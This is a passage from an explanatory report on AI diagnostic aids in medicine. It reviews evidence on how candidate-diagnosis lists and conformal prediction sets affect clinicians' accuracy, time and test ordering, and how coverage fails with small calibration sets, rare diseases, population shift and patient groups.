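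Lists also seem to help with rare diseases. In the PULSE study, junior specialists working alone were right in 25.6% of the cases involving diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The five who saw PULSE's answer afterwards were right in 47% to 50% of them. The model found conditions that trainees had left off their lists, such as Liddle syndrome, an inherited cause of high blood pressure. It also tended to favor dramatic explanations. For example, it could attribute a patient's high calcium level to cancer when the cause was immobility. A doctor who knows the patient has been in bed for weeks is well placed to catch that mistake, but an inexperienced doctor might miss it.

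### How much depends on the true diagnosis being listed

The checklist experiment and the Japanese trial both measured accuracy separately for complete and incomplete lists. This makes it possible to estimate how the average benefit would change with the list's coverage:

average gain = coverage × gain when listed − (1 − coverage) × loss when omitted.

Among the Berlin students, accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than with no help when the checklist included the right diagnosis, and 6 points lower when it did not. The average gain was therefore 10 points at the experiment's 50% coverage, and would be about 23 points at 90%. The checklist would improve average accuracy as long as coverage stayed above about 19%. Among the Japanese physicians, the gain was about 11 points and the loss about 8. These nearly cancelled out at 50% coverage, but the average gain would be about 9 points at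 90%. For these physicians, coverage would have to exceed roughly 40% for the checklist to improve average accuracy.

These estimates suggest that a list can be useful without being nearly perfect, and that the Japanese trial's disappointing result was due in large part to the decision to make half the lists wrong. The estimates are rough, because both losses and the physicians' gain could be due to chance. They also weight every diagnosis equally, so missing a heart attack counts the same as missing an abscess.

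There are two reasons to think they are too favourable to a list with high coverage. The first is that doctors would probably rely on such a list more than the study participants relied on theirs. The students had been warned that their checklist might be incomplete, and some of the Japanese physicians said they had sensed that certain lists were wrong. A doctor who has seen the software succeed in nine cases out of ten has less reason to look beyond the list in the tenth, so the loss when the list omits the true diagnosis could be larger than 6 or 8 points.

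When software omits the true diagnosis from its list, the case is unlikely to be one that doctors find easy. Japanese physicians who never saw the software's list were right in about 73% of the cases where it contained the true diagnosis, but in only 39% of those where it did not, even though the omitted diagnoses were mostly common illnesses such as pneumonia and heart failure. Doctors are therefore less likely to catch an omission than their overall accuracy would suggest.

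## How much time and work do candidate lists add?

To get a list of candidate diagnoses, someone may have to type in the patient's findings. The clinician then has to read the list, weigh each candidate, order tests to exclude some of them and perhaps record a reason for dismissing the rest. Researchers have timed the typing, counted the tests and timed the reading and weighing, usually together. None of the studies described below measured the record-keeping.

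For qualified doctors, a list typically added about a minute or less per case compared with working unaided. In one trial it saved time because it replaced doctors' usual ways of looking things up. This evidence comes from ordinary candidate lists and other AI advice, not from clinicians using prediction sets with a statistical guarantee.

### Typing, reading and weighing

A program that works from symptoms needs someone to supply them, whereas software that classifies a scan or a tissue slide already has its data. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a comparison on 60 written cases. The median time to a result was more than three minutes with older programs that list candidate diagnoses and about 20 seconds with general-purpose language models.

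Typing can also be useful in itself. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues asked 34 London GPs to see actors playing patients. In the first session, the GPs used their normal record system. In the second, the software displayed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses as soon as they entered the main complaint. To keep the list up to date, they had to enter symptoms as they went, and they recorded 12.4 items per patient instead of 1.6. Even so, the average consultation lasted 14.4 minutes with the list and 13.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the GPs normally wrote their notes at the end, so some of the typing probably replaced notes they would have written later. Their working diagnosis was right in 58.3% of consultations with the list and 49.5% without it.

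The clearest figure for how long a candidate list takes to read comes from a 2006 study of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses from a typed description. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, medical students and paediatric doctors worked through simulated cases online. They spent a median of six minutes reading each case, picking out the features to enter and writing down their plans. They then spent a median of one minute reading ten suggested diagnoses and revising their plans. Consultants took 42 seconds for this step, and students took 3 minutes 42 seconds.

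One minute for ten suggestions is six seconds each, so most participants must have dismissed most of the list at a glance. That is often reasonable. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) cites a comparison of four such programs in which experts considered only 21% to 46% of the listed diagnoses appropriate. But a quick reader can also miss an important diagnosis. In the Isabel study, one participant left meningitis and encephalitis out of the plan after seeing them in the list, although an expert panel had judged them essential to consider.

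Participants omitted at least one essential diagnosis in an average of 5.5 of their 12 cases before seeing the list and 5.0 afterwards. At a minute per case, they spent 12 minutes on the list, or roughly 23 minutes for each such error avoided. Their own lists of diagnoses also grew from 3.9 to 5.7, and 0.7 of the 1.8 additions were irrelevant. Students, the least experienced participants, spent the longest on the list and added the most irrelevant diagnoses, 1.1 per case compared with 0.3 for consultants.

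### Do more candidates lead to more tests?

An irrelevant diagnosis adds little work if the doctor only writes it down, but much more if the doctor investigates it. In the Isabel study, this rarely happened. The number of irrelevant or harmful tests rose by only 0.09 per case, and participants added an inappropriate test in 7 of 751 attempts. They more often dropped an important test they had already planned, in 44 attempts. In another 70, the list prompted them to add at least one important test.

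GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study ordered an average of 2.83 tests per patient with the list and 2.51 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful increase. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 fewer tests per patient with the list to 1.20 more, and even one extra test per patient would add noticeably to a practice's workload. Simulations may also miss pressures that affect testing in real practice. The patients here were actors, so a missed diagnosis could not harm them, and nobody had to arrange the scans.

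### A trial in four emergency departments

The best evidence from real patients is the DDX-BRO trial, which Hautz, Marcin and colleagues ran in four Swiss emergency departments between June 2022 and June 2023 and reported in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (2025). The trial used Isabel Pro, a successor to the program in the 2006 study. Its lists have no coverage guarantee, although Riches and colleagues' review found that about 89% of them contained the right diagnosis.

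The researchers chose adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, because their diagnosis was likely to be difficult. Each department alternated between periods with and without the software, in random order. In the periods with the software, a study nurse entered the patient's basic details and main symptom. The resident physician took a history, examined the patient, typed in the relevant findings and received a list of possible diagnoses. If necessary, nurses reminded the residents at least twice to use the software.

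Hautz and colleagues' main outcome was a composite they call diagnostic quality risk. A patient counted as having a problem if, within 14 days, they died, needed unscheduled medical care or had their diagnosis changed, or if they moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of arriving. The analysis covered 559 patients seen with the software and 645 seen without it.

| | With Isabel Pro | Usual care |
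|---|---|---|
| Any diagnostic quality problem | 18% | 18% |
| Diagnosis changed by follow-up | 7% | 9% |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 10% | 7% |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| CT scan | 40% | 38% |
| Ultrasound | 46% | 48% |
| Sputum test | 25% | 19% |
| Median time in the department | 4.5 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Median cost of the emergency visit | 884 francs | 908 francs |

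Unscheduled care within seven days was more common with the software (odds ratio 1.60, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.45), the only statistically significant difference in the table. This is one harm we would expect if a list had led clinicians to send more patients home with the wrong diagnosis. But the differences at three and 14 days were not significant, and with this many secondary outcomes one of them could easily reach significance by chance.

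The trial found no sign that the list led to more scans or higher costs. It is less informative about the doctors' own work, because patients spend much of an emergency visit waiting, and a resident could lose several minutes to the software without making anyone's stay longer. Study nurses also did part of the data entry and all of the reminding. A hospital that bought the software would have to find someone else to do this work or leave it undone.

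Of the work that candidate lists might add, record-keeping is the hardest to estimate from the trial. In both groups, nearly four-fifths of patients left the department with no alternative diagnosis recorded beside the main one, so the residents seem to have written very little about the candidates they rejected. If a hospital required a reason for rejecting each of nine candidates, and each reason took 15 seconds to write, the notes would take more than two minutes per patient. That is longer than consultants in the 2006 study spent reading the whole list.

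### Why did the list make no difference?

Hautz and colleagues think it unlikely that the residents opened the software only because they had to. Judging by the usage logs and questionnaires, the residents almost always used it as intended. They skipped it for just 40 of the 559 patients, and leaving out those patients did not change the result.

A better explanation is that a list corrects only mistakes in reasoning, which are the only kind a doctor can make when a written case supplies the facts. In an emergency department, a doctor who is often interrupted while looking after several patients may never ask the question that would have revealed the diagnosis, and Isabel Pro can't make up for the missing answer.

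In both groups, the residents also discussed every patient with a senior emergency physician before discharge. Two doctors are more accurate than one, and the senior physician may already have raised the diagnoses that a list would have added. Hautz and colleagues suggest testing such software where doctors have less support, such as in local health centres. That fits the earlier finding that less experienced clinicians gain the most from lists, although a doctor working alone would have nobody to catch a misleading suggestion.

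The outcome was a crude measure. When specialists reviewed the records of 50 patients who had been counted as having a problem, they found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in only 54%. Many of the others presumably came back for reasons that no list could have changed. Hautz and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 12% to 7%, which would have required the list to prevent about two-fifths of all problems. The confidence interval for the actual result ran from about five fewer problems per 100 patients to about four more.

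The component that a list could most directly affect is the share of patients whose diagnosis later changed. That share was two percentage points lower with the software, a difference that could be due to chance but would be worthwhile if real. The fall occurred only among women, from 13% to 7%. The researchers had not expected this pattern and regard it as a lead for further study.

So the trial is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one. In the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz concludes more broadly that the AI available at the moment will not solve misdiagnosis. But the trial tested one product, in 2022 and 2023, and current language models work very differently. Still, a hospital considering a list generator should want better evidence than good results on written cases, because Isabel Pro had those too.

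### A copilot that listens to the consultation

Newer software can avoid most of the typing. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a program that transcribes the consultation and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The program was randomly switched on or off for each consultation. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors could not look anything up, with or without the program.

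The main outcome was whether the doctor's final list of up to three diagnoses contained the right one. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, it did in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The diagnosis that doctors put first was right in 57.0% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Average consultation time rose 10.7% with the copilot, from 329 to 364 seconds.

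The extra 35 seconds per consultation came with about 12 more correct lists per 100 consultations, or just under five minutes of added time for each additional correct list. Because the gain in accuracy is uncertain, that figure could be anywhere from about two and a half to 22 minutes. A doctor who saw 30 patients a day would need roughly 18 extra minutes. Nobody had to type for the software, so the added time presumably went on reading the display and following up its prompts. The extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the better diagnoses, because the gain remained when the researchers adjusted for consultation length.

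In the hardest quarter of cases, accuracy was 44 percentage points higher with the copilot, but in the easiest quarter it was about 8 points lower. If that pattern is real, doctors were spending extra time on easy cases and getting worse results. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without the copilot had got a case right, and there were only about three such attempts per case. With so few attempts, luck will have made some cases look easier or harder than they were, which would exaggerate the contrast between the two groups.

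When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant and, as in the Japanese trial, many of these errors would have happened anyway. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the software, among its authors' affiliations.

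### When a list replaces a search

Doctors who are stuck on a case often look things up, so it may be fair to compare the time a candidate list takes with the time a search takes. McDuff and colleagues found almost no difference in the AMIE experiment. Physicians took an average of 7.29 minutes to revise their diagnoses with the language model and 7.19 minutes with search alone, even though they had never used the model before.

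In a 2026 trial called ALLIANCE, physicians using a language model spent much less time on each case. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues gave three difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale as a medical product in Europe, and the others used their usual resources. Physicians with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case on average, compared with 206 seconds for the others, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The Prof. Valmed group's top diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the other group.

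In Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians using Prof. Valmed reached the same accuracy as the other group in less than half the time, saving 112 seconds. The two groups had started at 22.2% and 23.3%, so both kinds of help improved accuracy by about the same amount. The time saved may not be a clear gain, because the other group may have spent some of it checking their answers. Physicians using Prof. Valmed had an average confidence of 57% in their answers, but only 33% of the answers were right, and the researchers saw signs that many relied on the software too much. In a clinic, an overconfident doctor might skip a test or a call to a specialist, and a trial that ends with the diagnosis can't detect that.

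Some of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite pattern in medical students. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with a language model were significantly more accurate than those using conventional resources, but took 505 seconds per case compared with 287. The physicians were quicker with their list but did no better. Two trials with different participants and software can't establish a rule, but they suggest that when a list saves a lot of time, clinicians may be skipping the thinking that would have made it useful.

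### Feeling less busy

Besides timing a task, researchers often measure work with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the task's mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) found that the two measures can give conflicting results in a study of 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. The system they used, AICare, shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements drive it. Clinicians have to check this information in much the same way as they would a prediction set or a plain list of candidates, although AICare shows neither.

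Clinicians rated their workload at 41.6 out of 100 with AICare and 47.5 without it. Yet the nine senior clinicians whose work the researchers could time averaged 132 seconds per case with the system and 114 without it. The three juniors averaged 75 seconds with it and 111 without it. With so few people, both differences in time could be due to chance. But in screen recordings, the seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve and compared different views of the data far more often than the juniors did. This makes it plausible that experts spend time testing the software's reasoning, perhaps without experiencing it as a burden. If so, a hospital that measured only how busy its doctors felt would miss the extra time.

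Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 participants. Workload generally fell in the 13 studies of software for writing up consultations, but a candidate list gives clinicians more to consider instead of removing a chore. Only six studies covered image analysis or decision support, and their results were mixed. One decision tool roughly halved the mental demand that paediatric doctors reported. A sepsis alert system for children increased reported workload from 43 to 57. A program for reading prostate scans left workload about the same but increased reading time from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence in both areas as very low. They also note that no study used a validated measure of the effort of checking an AI's output, which is probably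 the main mental burden of a prediction set.

### Weighing the time against the diagnoses

As an invented example, suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients, its top label is wrong for 20 of them, and a clinician who saw only that label would follow it. A prediction set contains the true diagnosis for 16 of the 20, a rescue rate of 80%, and the clinician picks it out for 4 of those 16. Among the 80 patients whose top label was right, the clinician switches to a wrong diagnosis from the longer list in 1.6 cases on average. The net gain is 2.4 correct diagnoses compared with showing only the top label.

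If sets average 1.5 candidates beyond the top label and each candidate takes 20 seconds to consider, the clinician spends 30 seconds per patient, or 50 minutes for 100 patients. That is about 21 minutes for each additional correct diagnosis. The Spanish doctors spent a similar amount of time, 35 seconds. If each candidate took six seconds, as in the Isabel study, the total would be 15 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how often the clinician recovers the true diagnosis when the set contains it, which is 25% of the time in the example. At 10%, the clinician would recover 1.6 patients and lose 1.6, so the 50 minutes would bring no net gain. In the checklist experiment and the Japanese trial, listing the true diagnosis led participants to correctly diagnose very roughly 50% and 40%, respectively, of the cases they would otherwise have missed, so 25% looks cautious. But those participants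 had not seen software rank a wrong diagnosis first immediately beforehand.

Longer sets take more time. They reduce the number of correct diagnoses only if the extra candidates cause extra mistakes. The table assumes that mistakes increase in proportion to the number of extra candidates, and that the sets still contain the true diagnosis for the same 16 patients.

| Extra candidates per patient | Minutes per 100 patients | Net gain if clinician recovers 10% | Net gain at 25% | Net gain at 50% |
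|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | +1.1 | +3.5 | +7.5 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 0 | +2.4 | +6.4 |
| 3 | 100 | −1.6 | +0.8 | +4.8 |
| 5 | 167 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +2.7 |

With a recovery rate of 25%, the gain turns into a loss at 3.75 extra candidates. The time becomes hard to justify well before that point, since at three extra candidates each additional correct diagnosis takes more than two hours. The top row overstates the benefit of short sets, because a set with fewer candidates would usually contain the true diagnosis less often.

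The number of cases in which the set misleads the clinician matters just as much, because the top label was already correct for 80 of the 100 patients in the example. If the clinician went wrong in 5% of those 80 cases instead of 2%, the four losses would cancel the four gains. In the easiest quarter of the copilot cases, accuracy fell by nearly 8 points. At that rate, the set would mislead the clinician in about six of the 80 cases and do more harm than good.

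A conformal set has an advantage over a fixed-length list if it is shorter when the model's top label is right. Suppose the average of 1.5 extra candidates comes from 1 for patients whose top label is right and 3.5 for the others. The total time is still 50 minutes, but the clinician spends 27 minutes on patients who didn't need the set, compared with 40 for a fixed-length list.

The example leaves out tests, which could easily add more work than the reading does. The 100 sets contain 150 extra candidates. If one in ten of these led to a test, the clinician would order 15 tests for 2.4 additional correct diagnoses, or about six tests for each one. That might be worthwhile for a blood test that the laboratory can run on a sample it already has, but not for a biopsy.

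## When do sets leave out the true diagnosis more often than promised?

Prediction sets often contain the true diagnosis less frequently than the hospital intended. The estimates of time and tests were based on sets meeting that target. Some hospitals calibrate on too few cases, or on cases unlike the patients they now see. Even when sets meet the target overall, the misses can fall mostly on one disease or one group of patients. Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who scored statistically guaranteed sets against recorded labels, with no clinician involved.

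### Too few calibration cases

The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this is the wrong average for a clinic, which calibrates once and applies the same cut-off to every later patient. If the calibration cases happened to be easy, the cut-off is too strict, and sets will leave out the true diagnosis more often than promised until somebody recalibrates.

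When a model is calibrated on ten cases with a 90% coverage target, the cut-off is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage will be below 85% if all ten cases come from the 85% of patients with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. When Kladny and colleagues calibrated a model on images of colon tissue, 19% of the calibrations with ten cases gave coverage below 85%.

For larger calibration sets, Angelopoulos and Bates show that the coverage a hospital will get follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the target error rate, and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 cases and an α of 0.10, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

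| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 99 | 90.0% | 3.0 | 6% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 999 | 90.0% | 0.9 | almost zero |

Kladny and colleagues conclude that the guarantee for a single calibration set is useful only when the set is very large. That seems too pessimistic for common conditions, where a few hundred cases remove most of the risk of a serious shortfall. It is closer to the truth for a rare disease, because a hospital may never see 50 cases of it. The table's figures also apply to independent cases, and a thousand image tiles from the slides of 20 patients contain much less information than data from a thousand patients.

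A hospital with few cases can reduce its risk of low coverage by accepting longer sets. With 99 cases, using the 90th smallest score as the cutoff leaves a 46% chance that long-run coverage will be below 90%. Using the 94th smallest lengthens the sets, which raises average coverage to 94% and reduces the chance of falling below 90% to 6%.

### Rare diseases

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage for each disease, weighted by how common the disease is. If a disease affects 5% of patients, the sets can miss every case of it and still reach 95% coverage overall.

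Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder version of this in a test on images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage matched the target, but the sets covered ordinary moles, the most common condition, more often than required and the other six conditions, including melanoma, less often. The researchers point out that a clinic would want the reverse.

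*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) describes a prediction set that left out the true diagnosis, dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. Dermatofibroma was the rarest of the eight conditions in the data, with 239 of the 23,254 images. The set, which had an 80% coverage target, listed basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. Every candidate was a cancer or a possible precursor of one, so a doctor who trusted the set might well have ordered a biopsy.

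The standard remedy is to calibrate by class, as in the Parkinson's study described earlier. The designer computes a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only the calibration cases with that diagnosis, and compares each label with its own cut-off. The guarantee then holds within each disease, so at a 90% target the sets include melanoma for at least 90% of the patients who have it.

Each disease now needs its own calibration cases. At a 90% target the minimum is nine, because with eight the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. At 95% the minimum is 19. A disease with fewer cases has no usable cut-off and has to be included in every set. With nine cases, there is still a 23% chance that coverage for the disease will be below 85%.

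This makes the sets very large when there are many rare classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) measured the effect at a target coverage of 90%, using photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a handful of images. They mention diagnosis as another field with many rare classes, but they tested their methods only on plants and animals.

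| Method | Average number of labels | Species covered no more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One cut-off, with probabilities adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

The adjustment in the last row divides the model's probability for a label by that label's share of the training data. Suppose a patient has a 0.60 probability of a disease that accounts for 40% of cases and a 0.05 probability of one that accounts for 1%. The adjusted values are 1.5 and 5, so the rare disease enters the set first. The designer then chooses a single cut-off in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee for overall coverage. Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are right, no other method with the same average set length achieves higher coverage when every class counts equally. The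 method still doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular class, and it left 180 species poorly covered.

A designer can also multiply the adjusted value by a weight for the classes that matter most. When Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to 33 threatened species, coverage of those species rose, the sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. A hospital could give extra weight to melanoma or meningitis, but someone would have to decide how much weight each disease should get.

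Their other method blends the two kinds of cut-off. When each species has only its own cut-off, a species with too few calibration images enters every set, even when its probability is zero. Giving 99% of the weight to a species' own cut-off and 1% to the shared one reduced the average set from 780 labels to 7.6. If the shared cut-off requires a probability of 0.20, the blended one requires 0.002 for a species with too few images, which is enough to remove hundreds of labels with almost no probability. In theory the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%, but in their tests coverage stayed close to 90%.

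Ding and colleagues also simulated two kinds of reader. One always recognised the right label if it was in the set, and the other picked a label from the set at random. Separate cut-offs for each species worked well only for readers who behaved mostly like the first. The prevalence adjustment worked for both, and gave more even results across species than a single unadjusted cut-off. The simulation left out the time and effort of reading a set, so it understates the drawbacks of long sets.

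Mehrtens and colleagues question whether a hospital that manages to collect many more cases of a rare disease should use them for calibration. Training on those cases might improve the model, which could raise coverage of the disease and also shorten the sets, while calibration can raise coverage only by making the sets longer.

### Short sets and confident mistakes

Coverage also varies with the size of the set. In the skin test by Mehrtens and colleagues, singletons (sets with only one diagnosis) contained the true label more often than the target required. The researchers still warn against treating a singleton as a guaranteed answer, and they criticise published studies that used conformal prediction to pick out reliable cases this way. Singletons are usually accurate because a model's confidence is usually informative, not because of the coverage guarantee.

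In one example, there are two possible labels and coverage is 90%. One system returns only the correct label for 80% of patients, only the wrong label for 10% and both labels for 10%. Another returns both labels for 90% of patients and only the wrong label for 10%. The two systems have the same coverage, but when they return a single label, the first is right eight times out of nine and the second is never right.

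Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that the more confident the model was in a wrong top label, the less likely the set was to contain the true one. A high top probability leaves little for the other labels, so the set stops adding labels before it reaches the right one. This is a problem for clinical use because doctors most need the set's alternatives when the model is confidently wrong.

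They try to detect such mistakes by comparing each new image with the training images. Their trust score is the distance to the nearest training image from any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest one from the predicted class. A score below 1 means the image is closer to another class than to the predicted one. The cut-off depends on both the trust score and the model's confidence, so that a doubtful prediction gets a longer set.

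The benefit was small in the one medical test, which was run on the photographs of 114 skin conditions that Lu and colleagues had used. Coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, a difference within the margin of error, and the average set grew from 27.3 labels to 30.2. A dermatologist would have little use for a list of 27 conditions, so this model needs to improve before it matters much how its misses are spread across skin types. On everyday photographs, the method made coverage more even, but on one large collection it also lengthened the average set from 4.3 labels to 22.4.

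### A different hospital, or a different mix of patients

Calibration cases usually come from the same source as the training data, but the software may then be used at a hospital with different scanners and patients. Mehrtens and colleagues tested the effect of such a change with a model that labels small patches of pathology slides as tumour or normal. They trained it on slides from three clinics, where it labelled 97.6% of patches correctly and its sets reached the target coverage. On slides from two other clinics, coverage fell below the target.

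Coverage can also fail when the images look the same but the mix of diseases changes. Mehrtens and colleagues resampled patches from the familiar clinics to change the proportion of tumours, and this again broke the guarantee. The failure happens because coverage differs between diseases. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas, then in a practice where 80% of the lesions are moles and 20% are melanomas, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. In a referral clinic where the lesions are split evenly between moles and melanomas, the same system has 82.5% coverage.

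Hospitals can respond to either kind of shift by recalibrating locally. In the pathology test, a new cut-off based on 1,000 patches from the unfamiliar clinics restored the coverage. This works if the local calibration cases have verified labels and resemble future patients. The hospital must recalibrate again after any large change in its equipment or patients. Recalibration also doesn't improve the model, so the sets have to be longer where the model is less accurate. If there are only two possible labels, a longer set contains both and doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

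If the disease mix is the only thing that has changed, a hospital can reweight the old calibration cases without labelling new ones. It needs to know the local mix, perhaps from its past records. For the referral clinic, each melanoma in the calibration set would count 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times and each mole 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times. The designer then finds the cut-off from the weighted scores. Relying more on a few melanomas makes the cut-off less stable, so 100 calibration cases give about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

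Reweighting assumes that the data for each disease look the same in both places. A new scanner would violate that assumption, and so would a clinic that sees melanomas at an earlier stage. Calibration by class relies on the same assumption but doesn't require the hospital to know its disease mix. If the sets cover 90% of the patients with each disease, they cover 90% of patients in any mix of those diseases.

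Coverage can fall short even when the calibration and test cases come from the same hospital. Hagos and colleagues studied cervical smears from one hospital in Kenya. With the plain probability cut-off and a 90% target, coverage on the test tiles was 81%, 85% and 86% for the three models. High-grade lesions made up 3.6% of the calibration tiles and 8.9% of the test tiles, but that change alone is too small to explain a nine-point shortfall. The labels may also have differed, because a fixed panel of four experts labelled every test tile, while the number of experts varied for the calibration tiles.

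APS, the method that adds up probabilities, kept coverage between 91% and 94% on the same tiles, but its sets were longer, at 1.7 to 1.9 labels compared with 1.3 to 1.5. The version that Hagos and colleagues used also includes the label that takes the total past the cut-off, so its coverage tends to exceed the target. This extra coverage probably offset the effect of the shift.

### Groups of patients

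A hospital can calibrate by patient group as it can by disease, with a separate cut-off for each group. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* tested this for six skin types, using the photographs of 114 conditions. At a 90% target, the paper's measure of the differences in coverage between skin types fell only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024. The same measure for set length rose from 3.5 to 9.7, and the lightest and darkest skin types got the longest sets.

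Lu and his co-authors interpret the longer sets as an accurate sign of greater uncertainty. But light skin had the highest rate of malignant conditions, and the darkest type made up only about 4% of the images. A patient with dark skin would then get a longer, less specific list because the developers had collected too few photographs of people with dark skin.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how equal coverage affects people's decisions. The study had preregistered hypotheses and recruited 600 lay participants for three nonmedical tasks. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or an emotion from a voice recording. Some had no help, some saw ordinary conformal sets, and some saw sets calibrated separately by the age group or gender of the person in the photograph, biography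 or recording. A fourth group saw sets without a conformal guarantee.

For each group, the researchers calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a right answer compared with no help. The benefit ratio in the table is the largest of these figures divided by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

| Task and grouping | Type of set | Largest coverage gap, in percentage points | Largest gap in average set length | Benefit ratio |
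|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, by age | Calibrated by group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by gender | Calibrated by group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices, by gender | Calibrated by group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalizing coverage across groups made the benefit less equal. To reach the same coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate, the system has to add labels to that group's sets and can remove some from the others. People do worse with longer sets, so the group that was already at a disadvantage gains least. With group calibration, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. The fall could easily be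 due to chance, as could several of the other results for single groups, so the argument rests mostly on all three tasks showing the same pattern.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set lengths across groups rather than coverage. A follow-up study, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), provides weaker evidence for this recommendation, using language models in place of human participants. It compared five ways of making sets on four tasks. Within each task, methods with more equal set lengths tended to help all groups more equally, while methods with more equal coverage tended to help them less equally.

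Tests with language models ranked the two methods that had been tried on people in the same order, but did not reproduce the size of the effects. In the voice task, group calibration raised the inequality in benefit from 1% to 28% among human participants and from 11% to 79% among the language models. Liu and colleagues therefore present their test as a cheap first screen. Their preferred method sets one cut-off for each cluster of labels that are similarly difficult for the model to predict, regardless of the person's group. It offered the best balance between helping the reader and helping all groups equally.

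Aiming for equal set lengths is riskier in medicine than in these tasks. If the model is worse for one group, keeping that group's sets short means omitting the true diagnosis more often, and clinicians tended to do worse than unaided colleagues when their list omitted it. The experiments counted all errors equally, but a missed cancer usually harms a patient more than two extra candidates on a list. A hospital would need to know both coverage and set length for each group before choosing which to equalize. Better training data for the disadvantaged group could improve both.

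Few medical studies report both overall coverage and coverage by group. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out to test fairness with prediction sets, using two collections of skin images, one from mostly white patients and one from a hospital in Asia. For the first collection, they report that the true diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in the set for 80% to 100% of patients with each condition, across age groups and both sexes. Coverage in each group should be at least that high, because the set includes those two labels. But they also report overall coverage almost exactly at the 80% target, which is hard to reconcile with groups that range from 80% upwards. They don't report coverage by group, which would have settled the question.

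For the Asian collection, the corresponding figures were roughly 70% to 90%, and most sets had several labels. The two collections had separate models, and the Asian one covered 12 conditions instead of eight, so these results don't show that the system is less certain about Asian patients.

### When experts disagree about the truth

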